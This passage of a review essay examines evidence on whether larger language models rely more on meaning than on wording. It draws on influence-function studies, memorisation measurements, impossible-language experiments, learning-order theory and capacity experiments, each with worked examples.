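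*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers a wider range of model sizes, with six Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The average contribution of a training text peaked midway through training in all but one of them. The kinds of source that contributed most varied with model size. The analysis does not separate wording from meaning, so it neither supports nor contradicts a shift from surface features to meaning in larger models.

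All of these rankings depend on influence functions finding the right texts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without a particular construction, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself". For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked what share of the ten most influential texts contained the construction. With the largest collection, the best results ranged from 30% for reflexives to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". For facts, the best results were 26% to 35%.

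Many of the other texts were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues describe separate work by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential but indirect sentences like this lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For reflexives, the share of exact matches fell as the amount of training text grew, and related constructions took up more of the list. This resembles the trend in Grosse's study, but most of the models differed only in how much text they trained on, not in size.

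### Copying text word for word

Larger models memorise more text word for word, which one might not expect if they relied less on form in general. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave language models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models continued them exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of exact continuations by about 19 percentage points. The researchers included many passages that occur repeatedly in the training text, so the share for ordinary passages would be much lower. Many developers now remove repeated text, so the figure may also be too high for current models.

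Grosse and colleagues found signs of memorisation at every model size they studied. When the answer was a famous quotation, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential training texts all contained nearly identical passages. Apart from such quotations, they found no clear case of a model copying a whole sentence, although they may have missed subtler copying.

A model can thus get better at generalising by theme while also storing more exact wording, much as people, according to fuzzy-trace theory, store the gist and the exact words in parallel. An influence ranking may show either one, depending on the prompt. A study that used only quotations would find no shift away from shared wording, and one that used only open-ended conversation could easily miss memorisation.

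### Training on English in the wrong order

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested models' sensitivity to structure by training them on "impossible languages", artificial versions of English that break rules common to human languages. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky have argued that language models would learn these as easily as real languages, but earlier experiments found that GPT-2 learned them less well. Jia and colleagues trained eight models, with 0.1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on reordered text from a collection of about 10 million words.

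They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. The penalty for reordering is

penalty = (perplexity on reordered text / perplexity on ordinary text) − 1

A rule-based shuffle raised GPT-2's perplexity by 58%, from 23.24 to 36.79. This shuffle reorders all sentences with the same number of tokens in the same way. One version turns "He packs his very heavy suitcase" into "packs He heavy suit case very. his". The partial reversal inserts a marker at a random point and reverses everything after it. The random shuffle puts each sentence in a new order, with no rule to learn.

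| Model | Parameters (billions) | Rule-based shuffle | Partial reversal | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 58.3% | 9.9% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 39.3% | 7.6% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 36.6% | 6.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 21.8% | 5.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 22.3% | 5.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 22.4% | 5.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 17.0% | 2.9% | 39.3% |

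Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on grammatical structure and more on meaning. The penalties for the rule-based shuffle and the partial reversal both fall by about 70% from GPT-2 to the largest Qwen model, but much of this fall occurs between model families. At 3 billion parameters, the penalty for the rule-based shuffle is 37% for Llama and 22% for Qwen, and even the smallest Qwen model has a lower penalty than the larger Llama model. Within the Qwen family, that penalty stays near 22% from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and drops only at 14 billion, so the trend within the family depends on one model and needs to be replicated.

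The families differ in more than size. Before the experiment, Llama and Qwen had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, at least about a thousand times as much text as GPT-2. They had therefore already learned English words and which of them tend to occur together, and much of that still helps when the order is wrong. The paper does not make clear whether GPT-2 was also already trained or started from scratch. If it started from scratch, it had to learn English and the reordering at the same time.

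The penalties could also be lower because the model learns the reordering rule better. A model that works out where each word has moved can use its ordinary knowledge of English to predict the next word. This would be a gain in handling form. Jia and colleagues count a reordered language as keeping its full meaning whenever a fixed rule could restore the original order. By that definition, learning the rule is the same as recovering the meaning, so the scores can't show which of them improved. The difficulty of the rule also affects the penalty. Reversing the whole sentence, a simple rule, raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1%.

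The random shuffle is more informative because it removes the rule and keeps the words. A model that ignored word order would predict shuffled text as well as ordinary text, so its penalty would be zero. The penalty therefore reflects how much a model gains from normal word order. It grew with model size in both newer families, from 88% to 92% in Llama and from 34% to 39% in Qwen. We would expect it to shrink if larger models relied more on what words mean and less on their order.

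Jia and colleagues attribute the growth to random shuffling destroying meaning, since nobody can tell from the shuffled words whether the earth revolves around the sun or the reverse. Word order does carry meaning as well as grammar, so the experiment cannot treat it as a purely surface feature. Memorisation is another possible cause. The collection includes public books and simple encyclopedia articles, which the newer models had probably seen. If the larger ones remembered more of the original wording, shuffling would hurt their performance more.

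The researchers also disabled or added noise to individual layers. Earlier studies link lower layers mainly to grammar and higher ones mainly to meaning. Disabling a higher layer usually did more damage, which Jia and colleagues take as evidence that meaning matters more. But the damage from disabling higher layers shrank sharply as models grew, and in the 14-billion-parameter model the lower layers mattered more. That is hard to reconcile with larger models depending more on the layers that handle meaning. As in Keeman's experiments on emotion, each layer is also a smaller part of a deeper model, so disabling one should do somewhat less damage.

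*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also raises doubts about size as the explanation. Its exploratory analyses, on tasks that resemble invented languages, found that properties related to training and problem-solving strategy may predict performance better than size does. A useful control for Jia's experiment would be to apply the same reordering rules to strings of unrelated words. If larger models also learned the rules better there, better rule learning could explain their lower penalties without a better grasp of meaning.

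## Controlled training runs on order of learning and model capacity

Jia's models had been trained very differently before they saw any scrambled text, which made the effect of size hard to isolate. Researchers have more control when they train networks from scratch and choose the training material, the network size and when to save copies. In some of these experiments, they follow one network through training, which more closely resembles a child's development. In others, they train networks of several sizes on the same material to see what the extra parameters do.

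### Why a network learns broad distinctions first

In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a small network on facts about living things. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", it had to produce the right completions, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". At first, its activations were similar for all the items. They then came to differ between plants and animals, later between birds and fish and between trees and flowers, and finally between one bird and another. Rogers and McClelland attributed this order to properties that occur together. Things that move also tend to have skin and eyes, so training on each animal strengthens the distinction between animals and plants.

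Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli (2019) worked out the timing in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied a network with one hidden layer that only multiplies and adds. A method called singular value decomposition splits a table of items and properties into separate patterns, such as a contrast between animals and plants. The singular value of a pattern, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the network starts with small weights, the strength of each pattern inside it grows as

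a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)]

Here a₀ is the starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate. The pattern reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ / 2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals share four properties that the plants lack, the two plants share four that the animals lack, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or swimming. The contrast between animals and plants has a singular value of 3, and the contrast between the canary and the salmon has one of 1. With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the first contrast reaches half its final strength at time 8.01/6 = 1.33 and the second at 6.91/2 = 3.45. At time 1.33, the second contrast has only 1.4% of its final strength.

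Between these times, the network assigns "flies" and "swims" to both the canary and the salmon at half strength. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. The formula also fits the finding that children shift at different ages in different subjects, because each subject has its own singular values, which determine when its distinctions are learned.

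However, the formula has no term for meaning. The network learns the strongest pattern first, which would be visual if the data were a table of colours and outlines. In ordinary text, some of the strongest patterns are which words are common and which follow each other.

The theory also implies that a larger network adds finer distinctions to the broad ones a small network already has. The four items produce four patterns, two with a singular value of 3 (what the items have in common on average, and the contrast between animals and plants) and two with a singular value of 1. A network with only two hidden units has room for two patterns, so it would learn to separate animals from plants but never a canary from a salmon, however long it trained.

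### Verb classes before single verbs

Some psychologists think children form general grammatical patterns early, and that this is why they can interpret an unfamiliar verb from its sentence and make errors like "you can't happy me". Others think children first store how people use particular verbs and generalise later.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the same two orders in 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 Small. They used 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell", and 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk". The model read real sentences up to the words "to the", and the researchers recorded its probabilities for the next word. To compare two verbs, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

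D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P and Q are the probabilities after each verb, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose "public" follows one verb 80% of the time and "airport" 20%, and the percentages are reversed for the other verb. The divergence is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. It is 0 for identical predictions and 0.69 for predictions with no words in common.

The two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ from each other. By step 300 of 400,000, the classes were clearly separate. The difference between them peaked at about step 3,000, while verbs in the same class kept diverging until the end of training. The order was the same in three runs with different random starting points. For two smaller classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both changes began at the same time.

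Jian and Manning concluded that the model has a bias towards abstraction. To check this, they built a simple learner that only counts which words occur with each verb. In this learner, differences between individual verbs appeared before the verb classes separated.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied that counting can produce either order. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's predictions from that verb alone and share nothing between verbs. One of them used the formula

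estimated probability = (count + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words observed after the verb, V is the vocabulary size (1,000 in the simulation), and a larger k makes the learner more cautious. After one observation, the learner gives the observed word a probability of about 50% if k is 0.001 but only 0.2% if k is 1. Chance differences between verbs are therefore large at first when k is 0.001 and almost invisible when k is 1.

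With k at 0.1 or below, single-verb differences came first in at least 98% of runs. With k at 1, class differences came first in 70% of runs and single-verb differences in 17%. This is partly because the tests have different standards. The class test requires only that distances between classes be reliably larger than distances within them, however small both are. The single-verb test requires an average divergence of at least 0.01, which a cautious learner reaches late.

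The simulations show that a 50-step lead, measured in this way, is weak evidence for a bias towards abstraction, though they do not show that GPT-2 learns by counting. A more informative test would be to teach a partly trained model a new verb from a few sentences and check whether it then predicts nouns that it has seen only with other verbs of the same class.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that knowledge of a single verb is separate from knowledge of its class. Much of what a model learns about "give" is also true of "sell", so learning one verb includes learning its class.

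### Broad categories in an artificial grammar

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used an artificial language to control how categories nested. Every sentence had words from four categories in a fixed order (M, N, P, Q), with a filler word at the start or end. Each category contained 40 words. Most categories had subcategories of 20 words, and P and Q also had smaller ones of 10. A word from one small subcategory of P could precede only the 10 words in the matching subcategory of Q.

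In the model whose embeddings the researchers mapped, the categories of 40 words were distinct by step 24,000, those of 20 by step 69,000 and those of 10 by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 other models followed the same order, as did those of models trained on six rearrangements of the grammar. Early in training, one model gave its 40 highest probabilities to the 40 Q words, but it ranked some Q words that could never occur in that sentence above others that could. It had overgeneralised, much as Saxe's network does when it attributes swimming to a canary.

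The model may have learned the broad categories first because they lowered its prediction error the most. The language has 170 words. Learning that the next word belongs to Q narrows the choice from 170 words to 40, which lowers the error by ln(170/40) = 1.45. Each later step halves the choice and lowers the error by only ln(2) = 0.69. The training data also contained many more examples of the broad pattern than of any narrower one.

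The models had one layer and four-dimensional embeddings, so limited capacity may have delayed learning of the finer categories, but Wang and colleagues did not vary model size. The words in this language have no meanings, so the experiment compares broad and fine categories, not form and meaning.

### Single tokens before concepts

Other studies of training appear to find the opposite order. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed sparse-autoencoder features through checkpoints of Pythia models and found that features change from responding to single tokens to responding to concepts. Results were similar in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, although the study looked at only one early layer in each.

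Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations spread over. In Pythia and OLMo models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the activations first collapsed onto a few directions, then expanded into many, and later became more compressed again. Memorisation of short word sequences peaked during the expansion, so the models depended heavily on exact wording at that point.

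Much of the conflict comes from two senses of "abstract".

| Study | Earlier in training | Later in training | What "abstract" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Animals and plants | Canary and salmon | Covers more items |
| Jian and Manning | Verb classes | Single verbs | Covers more verbs |
| Wang and colleagues | Categories of 40 words | Categories of 10 words | Covers more words |
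| *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* | Single tokens | Concepts | Depends less on the exact token |

Both orders can occur in one model. Every token has its own random embedding before training begins, so a feature that responds to one token needs almost no learning, but the model has to learn verb classes from the text. A model could start with unrelated tokens, sort them into broad groups, and then learn finer distinctions that apply across different wordings. The first three rows of the table describe a change from general to specific, and only the last row is about independence from form.

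People also learn in this general-to-specific order in some tasks. *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics* (Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang, 2024) describes earlier research in which people learning a new category first compared objects with the category's typical member and later with the individual members they had seen. Adults make this shift within a short period of practice, so it does not depend on growing up.

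A similar order of learning also doesn't show that a model learns as a child does. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained models to match words with images, using 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. They converted the amount of training data into years of experience and compared the models with children. Children started to recognise the test words later than the models did, but then improved far more steeply. The models' curves come from separate models trained on different amounts of data, so they don't follow a single model as it learns. The difference in shape still suggests that more data alone doesn't reproduce what happens as children grow.

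### Why small models lose rare tasks

Order of learning would be enough to explain differences between sizes if a small model were simply slower. Given enough training, it would then catch up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that some differences would remain. They start from a standard formula for how a model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training text, D:

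error = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited text, the last term disappears but A/N^α, the penalty for limited model size, remains. At the researchers' value of 0.46 for α, this penalty is 35% as big for a model ten times as large. The formula may not hold for unlimited text, so the researchers also tested the idea directly.

They trained networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, each of which required the network to recover certain components of its input. All the tasks shared one hidden layer, whose width the researchers varied. In this setting, they proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

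utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying frequency by importance gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four hidden units therefore uses all of them for the common task, and the rare task gets its first unit only when there are five. The four-unit network could still have learned the rare task if trained on it alone.

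The trained networks followed this rule. Wider networks improved mainly on rare tasks, and narrow ones did not catch up even when trained ten times as long. Complex tasks have the same disadvantage as rare ones because their importance is spread over many features, each with low utility.

Huang and colleagues studied how narrow networks lose a rare task by withholding it for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting many examples of it at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. A narrow network learned something from each batch but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed, while a wide network kept enough to build on at the next batch. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, training on them produces only small updates, which leave the rare task's features mostly intact.

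Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two new tasks. In one, the model compared two tokens according to a hidden order of 100 tokens. In the other, it treated the two tokens as numbers and added them, wrapping around like hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half of which the researchers kept for testing. Versions of the tasks differed in frequency, from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches.

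Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They also did well on pairs that had never appeared in training, so they had learned the hidden order or the rule for addition, not just the examples. The models learned the task less well when the same number of comparison examples arrived in widely separated groups.

The researchers also measured whether training on ordinary text disturbed the neurons that carry out the comparison task. They calculated the cosine similarity between the update that would most improve the task and the updates from ordinary text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero, so ordinary text barely affected the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept changing the neurons used for the task.

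This is stronger evidence about the effect of size than most comparisons of published models, because the researchers controlled the text and the task frequencies. It does not cover small models trained on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The models also differed in depth, since the smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16. A developer can sometimes get the same benefit without a larger model. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training text may be cheaper than adding parameters.

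Their result may also help explain why children learn relations later than appearances. If relations are rarer in experience or involve more features, a learner with limited capacity will acquire them later or not at all. Mollica and Piantadosi gave a similar explanation using a model of family words, with simplicity in place of frequency.

### What extra width adds to the representation of a word

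Huang's experiments show which tasks benefit from extra capacity. To find out how it changes the representation of a word, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, divided the average activation for a word in a grammatical class into parts:

activation(i, c) = overall average + item(i) + class(c) + combination(i, c)

The item part is what "walk" has in common as a noun and a verb. The class part is what "walk" as a verb has in common with other verbs. The combination part is whatever remains. In this made-up example, each activation is a single number:

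| Word | As a noun | As a verb | Item part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Drink | 3 | 11 | +2 |
| Class part | −3 | +3 | |

The overall average is 5. Adding the parts for "walk" as a verb gives 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, but its activation is 5, so its combination part is −1.

Houghton and colleagues first trained about 37,800 small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how much each part affected the next word. The hidden layers had 8 to 256 units. In networks with a standard nonlinear step, as width grew, the combination part took up a much larger share of the representation, the item share fell, and the class share barely changed. Wide networks developed a small combination part even when the language contained nothing specific to combinations. It was detectable in 45% of such runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

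Extra width mainly let these networks represent what was special about each word in each class, rather than making them more abstract. It also let them predict the language far more accurately. Narrow networks lost the detail about word-class combinations first because there were many more combinations than words or classes.

The researchers then examined three Pythia models and three models trained on child-friendly text, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For 78 words that can be nouns or verbs, the item part made up 66% to 85% of the variation among the averages, the combination part 10% to 25% and the class part 4% to 8%. These shares exclude variation between sentences, which accounted for more than half of the total. The large item part agrees with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that word identity outweighs meaning in models' activations.

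However, the extra detail in the combination part can be about meaning rather than surface features. In the largest Pythia model, after the researchers removed the item part and the shared class part, a probe could still tell noun uses of a word from verb uses 94% of the time. "Walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb have the same spelling but differ in grammar and somewhat in meaning, so a model that separates them depends less on spelling. The combination part was almost absent at the embedding and grew through the layers, as expected if it depends on the rest of the sentence.

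### A change in the last layers of small models

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu compared models of different sizes over the course of training and found a difference that developed late. Xu asked whether the distances between a model's activations reflect what it needs to predict the next token. A model makes this prediction by multiplying its final activation by a table called the unembedding, which gives every token a score. Xu tested whether these distances agreed better with the directions the unembedding uses than with random directions.

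They did so in the middle layers of seven Pythia models and three models from other families. In the late layers, the agreement declined during training in Pythia models with activations of up to 1,024 numbers, even though their predictions kept improving. Models with activations of 2,048 numbers or more kept the agreement throughout training.

The small models still contained the information, but a few directions with very large variation dominated the distances. These directions had moved away from the ones the unembedding uses. When Xu removed the high-variation directions, the agreement returned. The small and large models therefore differed in how much these directions dominated, not in whether the information was readable. A similarity score on the late layers could make a small model seem less organised than it is.

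*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed individual features through training. None of the lasting features it traced came from layer 11 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but some came from layer 11 of the 410-million-parameter model. The comparison is uneven because layer 11 is the last layer of the smaller model and only the middle of the larger one.

Later work gives a reason not to judge representations by distance alone. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final activations of ten models (70 million to 8 billion parameters) along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the tokens' scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much.

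This happens because only a few tokens are plausible at any point. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends on a small difference between the scores for "cup" and "glass", and hardly at all on the scores of thousands of unlikely words. The weakly amplified directions carry much of that difference, so two models, or two checkpoints of one model, can have nearly the same distances between activations and still choose different words. The effect appeared at every size tested, so it is a problem for measuring large models as well as small ones.

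### When extra capacity would favour meaning

Under Huang's utility rule, larger models would rely more on meaning where surface cues are common and simple and the cases that require meaning are rare. For instance, shared words usually indicate that one sentence follows from another, so a small model could use its capacity to learn that shortcut. A larger model would also have room to learn the exceptions, such as sentences with the same words in a different order. This may be part of why the larger RoBERTa model relied less on word overlap, though the smaller one nearly caught up with more training.

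Better retention would also help a model rely on meaning when the examples follow a rule, because a model that remembers rare examples for longer has more chance of finding what they have in common, as the larger OLMo models did with the hidden order. Huang and colleagues point out that memorisation can help abstraction in this way. But the same ability lets a model remember examples that follow no rule, such as a rare name or the exact words of a quotation, and larger models do memorise more text word for word.

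Extra capacity also lets a model represent more detail of every kind. In Saxe's theory, a wider network learns weaker patterns as well as strong ones, whether the patterns concern spelling, grammar or meaning. Houghton's small networks used extra width mainly to represent combinations of word and class. This suggests that a larger model would distinguish more meanings and also more wordings, as Karne's comparison of the Gemma models seems to show.

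None of these mechanisms explains why a larger model would discard surface information. A model may discard it for lack of capacity, but that applies more to small models. If a larger model still relies less on form, the likely cause is that it has learned something else that predicts the next word better when form is misleading.
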